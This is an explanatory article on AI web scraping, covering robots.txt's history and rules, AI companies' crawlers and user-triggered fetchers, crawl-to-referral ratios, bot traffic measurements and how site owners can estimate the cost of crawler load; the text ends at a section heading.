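# AI web scraping: who obeys robots.txt, who pays for the server load, and what could replace the old norms

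## Crawlers, robots.txt and the exchange between websites and search engines

AI web scraping is the automated collection of web pages by companies that build artificial intelligence systems or supply data to those that do. The pages are used to train models, build search indexes, and answer users' questions as they are asked. A crawler (older names are robot, bot and spider) is a program that requests web pages automatically, usually by following links. Search engines have run crawlers since the 1990s, and robots.txt, the main tool websites have for steering them, is just as old. It is a text file at the root of a site in which the owner asks named crawlers to stay out of some or all pages.

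Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. This mattered little for most of thirty years, because the crawlers that site owners cared about belonged to search engines, which had their own reasons to comply and sent visitors in return. AI companies adopted the same convention, but they often send few visitors back.

### How a crawler fetches a page

A crawler starts from a list of addresses. *The text file that runs the internet* (Pierce, 2024) explains that the operator of a general search engine picks large, well-known sites, and the crawler downloads and stores a first page, then follows its links to download more pages. Each new address joins a queue, and the crawler needs a record of what it has already fetched. Some early crawlers kept no such record, or did not recognise that two differently written addresses led to the same page. The Dutch software developer Martijn Koster saw them request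 the same files from his server again and again. His *Robots in the Web* (Koster, 1995) also warned of "black holes", scripts that keep generating links to ever deeper pages, so that the queue never empties.

For each address in the queue, the crawler sends the site's server a request in HTTP, the protocol that browsers also use. The request includes a user agent, the name the program gives itself. OpenAI's training crawler, for example, sends a line that contains "GPTBot/1.4" and a link to a page about the crawler. The operator writes this line and can put anything in it, so a crawler that sends the user agent of an ordinary Chrome browser looks like a person from the user agent alone. The server also receives the network address (IP address) the request came from, and some operators publish their crawlers' IP addresses so that sites can check whether a request came from the crawler it names.

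The server sends back a status code and, if the request succeeded, the page. Codes in the 400s mean that the page is unavailable, and codes in the 500s mean that something failed on the server's side. The load on the site depends mostly on whether a copy of the page is ready. The copy may sit on the server's disk, in its memory, or with a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers stand between a site and its visitors, keep copies of pages and can filter traffic. Sending a ready copy takes very little work. Without one, the server has to run a program, query a database and assemble the page. Search results are the usual example, since two visitors seldom type the same query. Koster complained as early as 1995 that a search puts a far higher load on a server than a plain document does.

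A considerate operator can save the site some of this work. HTTP lets a crawler request a page only if it has changed since a given date. To use this feature, the operator must keep the date of every earlier copy, which few operators did in 1995.

### What robots.txt is, and what it was for

In 1993 the web had no agreed rules for how robots should behave. Putz (1993), in *WWW robots should be identified*, asked robot operators to publish their robots' IP addresses so that he could separate robot visits from others in his server statistics. Server load was a more serious problem. Koster once simulated 20 simultaneous retrievals from his own server, a Sun workstation, which made the machine unusable within minutes. In the week he wrote his 1995 paper, a visiting robot made 170 requests in a row and crashed a server that had run without trouble for weeks.

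The year before, Koster (1994) had proposed a remedy in *Important*, a message of 25 February to the mailing list where the web's developers talked. The standard he offered needed no change to servers, browsers or protocols. He had compiled a list of all known robots and reported that the major robot writers were in favour, and he begged subscribers not to start another argument about whether robots were good or bad. By 30 June, the members of a separate robots mailing list had agreed on a text. That text, The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), states that no standards body had endorsed it, that nobody enforced it, and that there was no guarantee all robots would use it. On 3 July, Koster (1994) reported in *ANNOUNCE* that most robots in operation already used the file or that their writers had promised they would.

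The standard stayed informal for a long time, and developers interpreted it in somewhat different ways, a problem that Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) describes. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued a formal version as RFC 9309. Koster wrote it with three Google employees.

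A short file might look like this:

```
# robots.txt for www.example.org
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
Allow: /search/help
Crawl-delay: 10

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The line with the # sign is a comment, and crawlers skip it. "User-agent: *" opens a group of rules for every crawler that the file does not name elsewhere. "Disallow: /search" covers all addresses on the site whose path begins with "/search", including "/search?q=tax". "Allow: /search/help" makes an exception for the help page. Both rules match that page, but *RFC 9309* gives precedence to the longest matching rule. If the matching rules are equally long, the crawler should follow the "Allow" line.

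"User-agent: GPTBot" starts a new group of rules, and "Disallow: /" closes the whole site to that crawler, since every path begins with a slash. A crawler named in the file follows its own group and ignores the one under the asterisk. An owner can easily lift a restriction by mistake this way. For example, giving GPTBot a group with a single rule about draft articles would release it from the asterisk group's rule about search pages.

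Koster devised robots.txt for overloaded servers, but it has never had a standard way to ask a crawler to slow down. Some site owners add a line such as "Crawl-delay: 10", which is meant to make crawlers wait ten seconds between requests. The standard, RFC 9309, permits crawlers to interpret extra lines of this kind but does not define this one. Anthropic's crawlers support it as a "non-standard" extension, while Google's crawler ignores it. Koster's *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion* (1996) considered a line for the request rate but ranked it as secondary, partly because one value would have to serve for a whole site. Accepted practice then was to wait at least 30 seconds between requests. Zyte's *75% of the web uses robots.txt* (2026) counted 1,373 sites with a crawl-delay among 11,100 of the most popular. The most common value was exactly ten seconds, which is probably a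 software default that nobody changed.

RFC 9309 also covers what happens when a crawler cannot get the file. If the server returns a code in the 400s, as it does when no robots.txt exists, the crawler may fetch anything. Crawlers therefore have permission by default, even when a site's owner has never heard of robots.txt. If the server fails with a code in the 500s, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed, but after a reasonably long time (the example given is 30 days) it may proceed as if there were no file. A crawler may keep a copy of robots.txt but should not normally rely on it for more than 24 hours.

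Robots.txt rules "are not a form of access authorization," Koster and colleagues write, and they advise owners who want real control to use a barrier such as a password. They add that a list of disallowed paths is public and so shows readers where to look. Koster already held this view in 2001, when he described the file in eWeek's *No Bots Allowed!* as information that administrators give to a robot, and nothing more. He also disliked using it merely to keep robots away from content that anyone could read, which he thought contrary to the spirit of free information exchange. Many publishers now use robots.txt in this way against AI crawlers.

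Robots.txt also covers only the fetching of a page, not what the operator does with it afterwards. Koster noticed in 1996 that site owners used "Disallow" both for pages that robots should not retrieve and for pages that they could retrieve but should not index, and that robots could not tell which was meant.

### Why search engines mostly complied

Pretty much all the well-known search engines respect robots.txt, according to John Mueller, a search advocate at Google whom Pierce interviewed. Nobody could force them to, but one reason they do is that there were never many of them. In 1994 a single person could list every robot, and the people who ran robots read the same mailing lists as the people whose servers they visited. When one operator warned that October that his spider would hit servers fairly hard, Fielding (1994), in *Re: Full-text indexing for WWW conference*, publicly called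 this irresponsible because other people were paying for the bandwidth. Koster wrote the following year of "considerable public pressure" on robots to comply.

That small community did not last, but web search came to be dominated by a few large companies whose crawlers identified themselves. A search engine also has to revisit sites to keep its index current. Site owners who felt abused could block its crawler at the server, and if enough important sites did so, the search results would suffer. The search engine's operator therefore has good reason to respect robots.txt, which takes almost no effort to read.

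Above all, search engines sent traffic to the websites they crawled. Tony Stubblebine, the chief executive of the publishing platform Medium, told Pierce that Google downloads all of Medium's pages and sends it significant traffic in return, while Google makes money from advertisements beside the search results. Technical experts, publishers and AI companies described the same exchange at a September 2024 workshop held by the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the internet's design. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) records that participants saw web search as "at least partially aligned" with publishers' interests, and that several thought AI training lacked any such relationship.

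This testimony comes from interested parties and does not measure how often search crawlers obeyed robots.txt. Still, Google and the publishers describe the bargain in the same terms, despite their many other disputes. eWeek reported that by 2001 many robots ignored the file, and the case that drew attention was that of Bidder's Edge, which crawled eBay to compile its own auction listings. In 2017 the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, announced that it would stop following robots.txt because rules written for search engines did not suit an archive. These known exceptions are consistent with the bargain, since neither organization offered websites search traffic in exchange for their pages.

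The purpose of robots.txt changed as servers grew more powerful. In 2024, Mueller said the file was usually less about a site's resources than about what its owner wanted crawled and indexed.

### The terms publishers could not add

Publishers had little room to negotiate. They could let Google in on the usual terms or stay out of its results, and robots.txt offered hardly any options in between. In 2006, associations of newspaper and book publishers, including the World Association of Newspapers, tried to change this with the Automated Content Access Protocol (ACAP). Some of its backers believed that Google was using their content without proper permission.

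They launched version 1.0 of ACAP in New York in November 2007. It split the old "Disallow" into separate permissions for crawling, indexing, following links, keeping a cached copy, and displaying an extract or thumbnail. A publisher could also set a date on which search engines had to remove a page from their index. Search engines had treated everything as open unless told otherwise, but ACAP called for an explicit yes or no.

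None of the major search engines supported ACAP. In Search Engine Land's *ACAP Launches, Robots.txt 2.0 For Blocking Search Engines?*, Danny Sullivan pointed out that a publisher who relied on ACAP commands alone would fail to block Google, Microsoft or Yahoo, because only Exalead, a much smaller search engine, would act on them. He described search engines as the gatekeepers and wrote that a command they did not support "might as well not exist". He had already warned, in a Search Engine Watch note on the project's 2006 briefing paper, that the pilot would go nowhere without a major search engine.

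In March 2008 Google's Rob Jonas told a media conference that robots.txt gave most publishers everything they needed, according to Journalism.co.uk's *Google rejects adoption of ACAP standard* (2008). Microsoft and Yahoo also declined to adopt ACAP, according to Seybold Report's *Google Claims Technical Difficulties Hinder ACAP Adoption* (2008).

Their reasons for declining are disputed. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, denied any wish to control publishers' information and said that ACAP did not fit the way Google's systems worked. His technical objection had some merit. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann observed in Laboratorium's *Automated Content Access Progress* (2007) that the project involved many more publishers than search engines, so it reflected what publishers wanted without much sense of what a search engine could do. Francis Cave, who managed ACAP's technical work,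 replied that tests with one search engine had shown that at least the features tested were feasible. Sullivan suspected that the search companies did not want to hand control of the standard to a group that had grown out of hostility to them.

Both explanations are probably partly right, and the result for publishers was the same. A new line in a text file has no effect unless crawler operators choose to read it, and publishers had no way to make them. Publishers could have hurt Google only by withdrawing their pages, which robots.txt already allowed, but they would have lost their search visitors. They were also not united, and four months after ACAP's launch, Times Online was the only publisher to have put it into use.

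### The crawlers that AI companies send

OpenAI runs separate crawlers for training and search. GPTBot collects pages that OpenAI may use to train its models. OAI-SearchBot indexes pages so that ChatGPT can find and cite them later, and it is the closer of the two to a traditional search engine crawler. A site owner can allow one and refuse the other in robots.txt. Sites that refuse OAI-SearchBot drop out of ChatGPT's search answers, although they can still appear there as plain navigational links. If a site allows both, OpenAI may crawl it once and use the result for both purposes.

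ChatGPT-User is a user-triggered fetcher, a program that loads a page as soon as a user's question or task requires it. OpenAI says robots.txt "may not apply" to these requests because a person initiates them. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that in December 2025 the company removed its earlier statement that the fetcher followed robots.txt. Anthropic, by contrast, lets website owners use robots.txt to block its equivalent, Claude-User.

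Whether a tool that fetches pages at a user's request counts as a robot depends on the definition. *The Web Robots FAQ*, from the early years of the standard, excludes browsers because a human operates them and they do not fetch linked pages automatically. A tool that opens one page at a user's request resembles a browser, but one that opens thirty pages to answer a single question looks more like a robot. In 1995, Koster thought the most dangerous thing about such tools was the number of people who might use them, and he suggested that a robot serving only one user might not be acceptable to the community.

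Some crawlers serve more than one purpose. Microsoft's Bingbot collects pages for both web search and AI. The organisation Common Crawl uses CCBot to gather a large collection of web pages, which OpenAI, Google and others have used to train models. A website owner who blocks either crawler to avoid AI training also blocks its other uses.

Third-party scrapers, companies that collect web data and sell it to others, are even harder to address by name in robots.txt. One of them is Zyte, the source of the crawl-delay count, which offers data "to feed AI" and advertises its main product as a way to avoid website bans. Nottingham and Krishnan note that many AI models use data from other parties' crawls. A site that disallows GPTBot is making a request only to OpenAI's own crawler, and that request doesn't cover pages that OpenAI or any other developer might buy from a scraper.

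## Why AI crawling upset that exchange

When a website lets a search engine crawl it, the site pays to serve the pages and gets visitors in return. AI companies' crawlers usually request far more pages than search crawlers do for each visitor they send, and some of the companies that use the data have little to lose by ignoring a site owner's wishes.

### What a crawler is worth to a site

Suppose that a visitor whom a search engine or AI service sends to a site is worth v, and that serving one page costs c. The crawl-to-referral ratio, k, is the number of pages an operator's crawlers request for each visitor its services send. Each page the crawlers fetch then earns the site v/k on average, so admitting them pays when

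v/k > c

If a visitor is worth two cents (v = $0.02) and serving 100,000 pages costs two dollars (c = $0.00002 per page), the site breaks even at v/c, or 1,000 pages crawled per visitor referred. At a ratio of 35,000, it spends $0.70 to get that visitor. These prices are hypothetical, but PatronView, a donor research database, measured the 35,000 ratio in its own logs for Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot and blocked the crawler, according to PPC Land's *Explaining crawl-to-referral ratio* (2026).

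The break-even ratio depends heavily on c. It falls to 20 if a page needs a database query and costs $0.001 to serve. A site can therefore benefit from letting a crawler read its articles but lose money when the same crawler loads its search pages. Hosting costs also vary too much between sites for one figure to apply to all of them.

Many publishers probably worry less about serving costs than about readers who get their answer from a chatbot and never visit. Lee and Payne, in *Unmasking the crawls with Attribution Business Insights*, call the combination of lost visitors and higher infrastructure costs a "double hit". An online shop may see things differently, since it gains if a chatbot recommends its sofas, even when nobody clicks a link. If s is the value of the visits lost per page crawled, and b the benefit of appearing in answers, the condition becomes

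v/k + b > c + s

The public argument has been mostly about k, probably because anyone with server logs can estimate it, whereas b and s are hard to measure.

### What the published ratios show

Most published ratios come from Cloudflare, a CDN that serves roughly a fifth of websites and sells tools for blocking crawlers and charging them. Belson and Rhea's *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* explains the method. Cloudflare divides the number of HTML page requests from one company's crawlers and fetchers by the number of HTML requests whose Referer header (misspelled in the standard) names one of that company's sites. Browsers use this header to report which site a visitor came from.

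*GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), by SEOmator, which sells search-optimisation tools, collected Cloudflare's ratios month by month. The table shows the number of pages requested for each visitor sent, and its last column covers 1 to 30 October.

| Operator | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
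| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Mistral | 22 | 29,943 | no visitors counted |

At the illustrative prices above, each visitor sent by Anthropic cost a site about 96 cents in January and one cent in October. In October, a visitor from OpenAI cost 1.6 cents, slightly less than the visitor was worth, and one from Perplexity cost eight cents. None of the three companies still takes tens of thousands of pages per visitor, as AI crawlers are often said to do, though Anthropic did at the start of the year. All three still take at least a hundred times as many pages per visitor as Google.

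Product changes explain much of the movement. SEOmator attributes Anthropic's fall to Claude features that cite and link to sources. Perplexity, whose answer engine has always linked to sources, greatly increased its crawling, and its referrals did not keep up. Its crawler's share of AI bot requests rose from 0.18% in June to 2.57% by October.

The main gap in these figures is that they leave out visits without a Referer header. Belson and Rhea acknowledge that Claude's own app does not send the header, and they believe the same of other companies' apps, so the ratios may be too high by an unknown amount. OpenAI's October figure shows how large the error can get. ChatGPT also adds a tag to the links it shows, so SEOmator could count its own visitors from ChatGPT by tag as well as by header. In the week of 13 September it had 274 tagged visits, of which 149 carried the header. In the week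 of 18 October it had 601, of which only three did. OpenAI's weekly ratio at Cloudflare rose from 361 to 1,995 while ChatGPT was sending this site more visitors.

The ratios also combine crawlers that a site can treat separately. A training crawler does not produce links, so its own ratio has no upper limit, but a company that runs both a training crawler and a search crawler gets a single blended number. Other versions of the metric count visitors differently: Cloudflare's dashboard for individual sites uses link tags instead of the Referer header, and Microsoft's analytics product has a third version. *Everyone Is Quoting The Same Number And Getting Different Answers* (Forrester, 2026) points out that even figures from one publisher with one documented method can differ by a factor of 30. Anthropic told Dataconomy (2025) that it could not confirm Cloudflare's numbers and that Claude's web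 search was sending rapidly growing traffic.

None of these versions includes the benefit of being cited. PPC Land reports a study from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The researchers attributed most of the loss to reduced exposure in AI answers. If they are right, b can matter more than the clicks counted in k.

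Other measurements also show that AI services send few visitors. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 sites that use the company's analytics, puts visits from AI chat at 0.1% of all human visits. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* cites data from TollBit, which sells content licensing and bot monitoring to publishers, showing that the click-through rate from AI tools to publishers' sites fell from 0.8% in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.27% in the fourth. Sites with AI licensing deals had much higher rates, but theirs also fell, from 8.8% in the first quarter to 1.33% in the fourth.

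### How much of the traffic is automated

Bots now make more than half of the requests for web pages that pass through Cloudflare's network. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts their share at 57.5% and says they passed half in June 2026, while *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human* (Rijo, 2026) says May. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had predicted in March that this would take until the end of 2027. Search Engine Journal reported another Cloudflare count in which people already made only 47% of HTML requests on 2 December 2025.

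Other companies measure different traffic and get different results. The security company Thales dates the crossover to 2023, whereas Known Agents still attributes only 35% of visits to bots. No company can observe the whole web, and bots that imitate people are hard to count. Cloudflare, Thales and TollBit also sell protection against bots, which gives them a reason to stress the problem.

Most bot requests have no declared connection with AI. SEOmator found that 54.6% of the requests Cloudflare classified in October 2026 came from non-AI bots, 35.0% from people, 6.3% from AI bots and 4.0% from crawlers such as Googlebot that serve both search and AI. Some of the non-AI share may come from scrapers that sell to AI developers without disclosing it. AI bots visit some sites far more than others. In the second quarter of 2025, TollBit counted one AI visit for every 50 human visits to the sites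 it monitors. By the fourth quarter, it counted one for every 31.

The purpose of AI crawling is also changing. Between the same two quarters, TollBit saw training crawls fall by around 15%, while fetches to answer users' questions rose by around 33% and search indexing by around 59%. On Cloudflare's network, AI search crawlers rose from 2.6% of AI-bot requests in January 2026 to 11.6% in October, and user-triggered fetchers from 2.2% to 3.9%. Training's share was about 44% in both months.

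This shift could improve the exchange for websites, since search indexes and live answers can contain links. It also ties requests to the number of questions people ask, so the load can keep growing after training ends.

### What a crawler's operator stands to lose

The operator decides how many pages to request, and the site pays to serve them. Economists call this an external cost, a cost that an activity puts on someone other than the party who decides on it. An operator that considers only its own interests will obey robots.txt when the expected loss from ignoring it exceeds the value of the pages it would have to give up. If B, L and R are the losses from being blocked, sued and publicly shamed, each multiplied by its probability, and D is the value of the data, the operator complies when

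p₁B + p₂L + p₃R > D

B alone can be enough for a large search engine, which has to keep its index current. A company that collects training data is in a stronger position because it can use one copy of an old article or book review for years, to train many models. By the time the site notices and blocks the crawler, the company already has most of what it wanted.

Some AI companies have given up part of this advantage by moving into search. OpenAI and Anthropic now need current pages for their answers, so a site that catches one of their training crawlers misbehaving can retaliate against the company's search crawler. Cloudflare can do the same on a larger scale. In 2025 it removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots after documenting that the company used undeclared crawlers with an ordinary browser's user agent. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare calls the loss of trusted status across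 more than 20% of web domains "a deterrent with teeth". Yet Perplexity kept crawling, and its declared crawler's share of AI-bot requests grew about fourteenfold in four months of 2026.

Newcomers risk less, since public shaming hardly hurts a company that few people have heard of, and site owners cannot name a crawler in robots.txt if they do not know it exists. ShapBot, which indexes pages for Parallel Web Systems' web data services, made 4.6% of all crawler requests on Cloudflare's network in October 2026, more than Amazon's crawler, but Cloudflare did not list it in its bot directory. Mistral's fetcher was not among the 40 names that site owners most often disallow in robots.txt, even though Cloudflare had counted no visitors from the company for three months.

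Buying data weakens the incentive further, because it separates the company that uses the pages from the one that collects them. If a site blocks the supplier, the AI developer can buy from another without having its own crawler blocked. The site may never learn who bought its pages, which makes a lawsuit or a public complaint against the buyer less likely. Toshit Panigrahi, TollBit's co-founder, told Digiday that most sites can use only one cybersecurity provider, while AI companies have dozens of interchangeable scraping tools. Panigrahi sells a remedy for this problem, but the imbalance is plausible, since a site is protected only if it stops every tool.

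The model is consistent with some companies obeying robots.txt. Companies that sell products and face legal risk have reasons to honour it, and some do so even where the immediate gain from ignoring it looks larger than the risk. Estimates of how often crawlers request forbidden pages range from 1.5% for all bots, according to Known Agents, to 30% for AI bots, according to TollBit.

### Whether a user's request counts as a visit

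Some requests for forbidden pages come from companies that say robots.txt does not apply to fetches triggered by a user. OpenAI tells advertisers that its crawlers stop immediately when robots.txt disallows them, but it does not promise this for ChatGPT-User, because a user's question triggers it. Perplexity says its fetcher, Perplexity-User, generally ignores the file for the same reason, according to Search Engine Journal. Google took this position in March 2026, when it added Google-Agent to its list of user-triggered fetchers. Anthropic, by contrast, says its fetcher obeys robots.txt.

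OpenAI's argument is strongest when someone pastes an address into ChatGPT and asks for a summary. The same person could open the page in a browser, which doesn't check robots.txt, and the site would serve the page once either way. It would be odd to refuse the request only because software reads the page first. The site may earn nothing from the request, but it also earns no advertising money from readers with ad blockers, who are still treated as human visitors.

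*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this comparison and argues that an AI agent acting for a person should have the same access rights as that person. The agent would also take on the person's obligations and have to identify itself. Sites could limit its request rate, but they should not block agents wholesale.

The comparison is weaker when the user only asks a question and the assistant chooses which pages to open. It may open dozens, and the user may look at none. A person doing the same research in a browser would see each site's name, advertisements and links to other articles. When the assistant does it, the site serves an automated program that chose the page itself, which is close to what robots.txt was designed for. OpenAI also says the rules "may not apply", which leaves site owners unable to tell when they do.

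Anthropic's policy is easier for a site owner to use, since the same robots.txt file governs training, search and live requests. But Claude may have to refuse to fetch a page that its user can open in a browser, perhaps because of a rule the owner wrote years ago with other robots in mind. Anthropic may also lose these users to assistants that ignore the file, so its policy will be hard to sustain if competitors do not adopt the same policy.

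A fetch seems more like a visit when the user picks the page, and more like crawling when the software does. A site can't tell which has happened from the user agent, and robots.txt can only address user agents. For now, whether a fetch is treated as a visit or as crawling depends on the company. A site that disallows both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User gives up its place in ChatGPT's search answers and may still receive live requests from ChatGPT-User. Sites disallow ChatGPT-User more often than any other fetcher, although OpenAI does not promise that it will comply.

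### Crawlers that serve both search and AI

Googlebot causes a different problem because Google uses the pages it collects both for ordinary search results and for AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer questions on Google's own pages. A site that blocks Googlebot to stay out of those answers also disappears from the search results. Google supplied 91% of the referrals that Cloudflare counted in October 2026, so hardly any publisher can give up that traffic.

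Under the earlier model, refusing Google would cost a site far more than refusing Anthropic. At a ratio of 3.8 and two cents a visitor, each page Googlebot fetches earns the site about half a cent, more than 260 times the assumed serving cost. At Anthropic's ratio of 484, a page earns about twice its serving cost. A small loss of readers to AI answers would therefore be enough reason to refuse Anthropic, but a publisher would accept a much larger loss to keep the visitors Google sends.

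Palmieri and Hufnagel report in *Google's AI advantage* that, among sites using Cloudflare's tool between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many blocked other popular AI crawlers as blocked Googlebot and Microsoft's Bingbot. Over two months, Googlebot reached about 1.7 times as many distinct pages as ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, and 167 times as many as PerplexityBot. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that publishers have "no realistic option" but to let Google crawl their content for search.

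Palmieri and Hufnagel argue that this also distorts the market for data. Google gets pages for its AI products without paying, so it has little reason to negotiate, and rivals are reluctant to pay for what Google gets free. They want Google to split Googlebot into separate crawlers for search and AI. The CMA rejected this remedy after Google said it would be too onerous. Cloudflare, which employs both writers, would benefit from a split because its customers could then use Cloudflare's tools to block the AI crawler.

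Separate permissions need not double the number of requests, however. If a site allows both uses, one crawl can serve both, as OpenAI's sometimes does. Publishers care about being able to refuse one use without losing the other.

In July 2026, Cloudflare announced that from 15 September customers who blocked AI training would also block Googlebot, Bingbot and Apple's Applebot. When the date came, it offered a milder option. Rijo (2026) explains in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that this option publishes a no-training request in robots.txt and lets the three crawlers in for search. Customers can still choose the full block, but they lose their search listings. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites refuse AI training, while fewer than 1% refuse search crawlers.

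Under the milder option, the companies still receive the pages, and the site has to trust them not to use the pages for training. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic now say they will honour a shared opt-out from training in robots.txt, as TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* reported in November 2026, but the opt-out doesn't restrict access to the content. Google introduced a separate control for keeping pages out of AI Overviews in June 2026, on the day the CMA imposed its first binding rule on the subject.

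### The case for open access

AI companies have a serious counterargument, which is that the web grew because anyone could read a public page without asking first, and a program that reads a page doesn't take it away from anyone else. When Dataconomy asked Perplexity about its crawling, the company replied that publishers can choose not to make their content public. Perplexity, OpenAI and Google share a position on fetchers that extends the same openness to people who prefer to read through an assistant.

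Openness also helps smaller developers. If every site demanded permission or payment, companies with large budgets could buy access and Google would keep much of its access through search, but a new competitor might get none. Publishers' interests vary. Those that want assistants to recommend or cite them gain from allowing crawlers, and Anthropic's Claude now sends many more visitors per page crawled than it did in January.

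These are good reasons to let software read public pages, but they do not settle how many requests it may make or who should pay for them. Even Bandara and colleagues, who want agents to have the same access as people, accept rate limits and expect agents to take on a reader's obligations. A publisher that follows Perplexity's suggestion and puts its articles behind a login keeps out AI crawlers, but it also turns away casual readers and makes the articles harder to find through search.

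## Measuring server load and finding who pays for it

The break-even calculation above used hypothetical serving costs, which site owners can replace with figures from their own records. Bandwidth is the easiest cost to measure, but most site owners who have published figures complain more about busy processors, outages and staff having no time for their normal work.

### How to cost a crawler's traffic

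A web server or CDN can log every request it receives, with the time, IP address, page, number of bytes sent and user agent. Google Analytics, Plausible and similar tools miss most crawlers because they count a visit only when JavaScript in the page runs, and most crawlers never run it. Google Analytics also excludes known bots by default, according to *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025), a study of museum, library and archive websites.

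Visitor statistics can also be too high, because some bots run JavaScript and are counted as people. Wikimedia first attributed a rise in visits in May and June 2025 to human readers, then updated its detection and attributed much of the rise to bots, according to heise online's *Wikipedia*. One institution in Weinberg's study first counted a million visits in March 2025 and cut the figure to 125,000 after filtering out suspected bots.

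A site behind a CDN needs two logs. The CDN's log covers all requests. The site's own server log covers only the requests that the CDN could not answer from a stored copy, which cost the most to serve.

The next step is to group the requests by crawler. For crawlers that identify themselves, the owner can sort by user agent and check the IP addresses against the operator's published list. Undeclared crawlers are harder to identify. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run the servers of kernel.org, which hosts the Linux kernel's source code, finds that a scraper's address makes three or four requests on average and never returns. He can only guess afterwards, from what it requested, that it was a scraper. By then it is too late to block the address, but he can still count its requests. Such requests belong in a separate group marked "undeclared", since the owner can seldom tell from the logs alone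 whether an AI company sent them.

For each group, the owner then estimates four costs:

| Cost | What to measure | How to price it |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | Gigabytes sent | The host's price per gigabyte, which is zero on some plans |
| Computation | Processor time spent building pages that had no ready copy | The price of renting a processor for that time |
| Staff time | Hours spent on outages, blocking rules and complaints | Wages, or the value of the work that staff postponed |
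| Spare capacity | Peak load with and without the crawler | The extra servers needed to stay online at the peak, or the harm from going offline |

If a crawler takes G gigabytes at a price of g each, T hours of processor time at t, and H hours of staff time at w, and if K is the cost of spare capacity, the total is

C = gG + tT + wH + K

Dividing C by the number of pages fetched gives c, the serving cost per page in the earlier break-even condition.

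K is the hardest term to assign to one crawler. Weinberg describes a server that normally uses 20% of its resources. A jump to 40% for a few hours bothers nobody and probably costs nothing, but at 90% or 100% the site starts to fail. Suppose one crawler adds 20 points to the normal load and another adds 50, so together they bring it to 90%. The smaller crawler seems to cost nothing when measured alone, and the larger one looks responsible for the whole failure, although the server could have handled either by itself. Dividing K in proportion to each crawler's load in the busiest hour is rough, but better than blaming whichever crawler arrived last.

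### PatronView's traffic

*99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) gives both server and analytics counts for PatronView, a donor database with about 1.5 million profile pages. In the week its owner published the post, in August 2026, the server answered 2.5 million requests and served 1.28 million full pages. Plausible, the site's analytics tool, recorded 5,977 pageviews, or about one for every 214 pages served.

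The title is accurate only if every unrecorded page went to a bot. Some people block statistics scripts, so it can't be quite right, but the error is small. Even if Plausible missed nine out of ten human pageviews, people would account for only about 60,000 pages, less than 5% of the total.

Some of these bots don't work for AI companies. Search-optimisation firms' crawlers had fetched the whole site repeatedly since its early days. But Amazon's AI search crawler, which had never sent the site a visitor, was fetching 117,000 pages a day by itself until the owner blocked it two days before the post appeared.

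The load was also very uneven. On 22 April, the site received 3.6 million requests from 361,844 IP addresses, nearly all of them in China. That is about ten requests per address, too few for any one address to stand out. The site averaged 42 requests per second that day, compared with about four in the August week. The location of the addresses does not show who was collecting the pages or why.

If each page is 100 kilobytes and takes half a second of processor time to build, the 1.28 million pages in the August week use 128 gigabytes of bandwidth and 178 core-hours. At seven cents a gigabyte and five cents a core-hour, bandwidth and processor time each cost about $9, for a total of $18, or about 0.0014 cents per page. If the owner also spends five hours on firewall rules, at $40 an hour, the total rises about twelvefold to $218.

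Spare capacity for traffic surges could cost more than generating the pages. At half a second per page, the August traffic keeps one core busy on average. The April flood would have kept 21 cores busy if the server had needed to generate a new page for every request. The owner of a small site has to pay for cores that sit idle on most days, turn requests away, or accept that the site will sometimes go offline.

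### Why rarely visited pages cost more

Suppose that a cache keeps each page for an hour after the server builds it, and that the page receives r requests per hour on average. Each new copy then answers about r further requests before it expires, so the share of requests for which the server has to build the page is

1/(1 + r)

The server has to build a page for about one in a thousand requests if the page gets 1,000 requests an hour, but for almost every request if it gets one a month. Human readers mostly want the same popular pages, so one copy can serve thousands of them. A crawler that works through a whole site mostly requests pages that nobody else has asked for recently. PatronView's 5,977 recorded pageviews that week could have covered at most 0.4% of its profiles.

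The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, has measured this effect on a much larger scale. It has two main data centres and five smaller ones that store copies of pages closer to readers. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) explain in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that a request for an article nobody has read for a while has to go to a main data centre, which costs more than serving a stored copy. During a migration, they noticed that only a fraction of the traffic reaching the main data centres ran JavaScript as a browser would. They then found that bots accounted for at least 65% of this traffic, but only about 35% of all pageviews.

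If these two percentages describe the same mix of traffic, a bot's pageview was about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to need the expensive route (65/35 divided by 35/65). The 65% figure covers only requests that reach the main data centres, so it does not mean that bots cause 65% of Wikimedia's costs. It also includes bots of every kind, because Wikimedia could not separate out those that collect AI training data.

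The load on search pages is even worse. Weinberg cites Jason Casden of the University of North Carolina's libraries, whose catalogue received about 15 searches containing the words "Finnish" and "music" in November 2024, then 11,329 on 4 December alone, from thousands of IP addresses.

### What bandwidth, processors and staff cost

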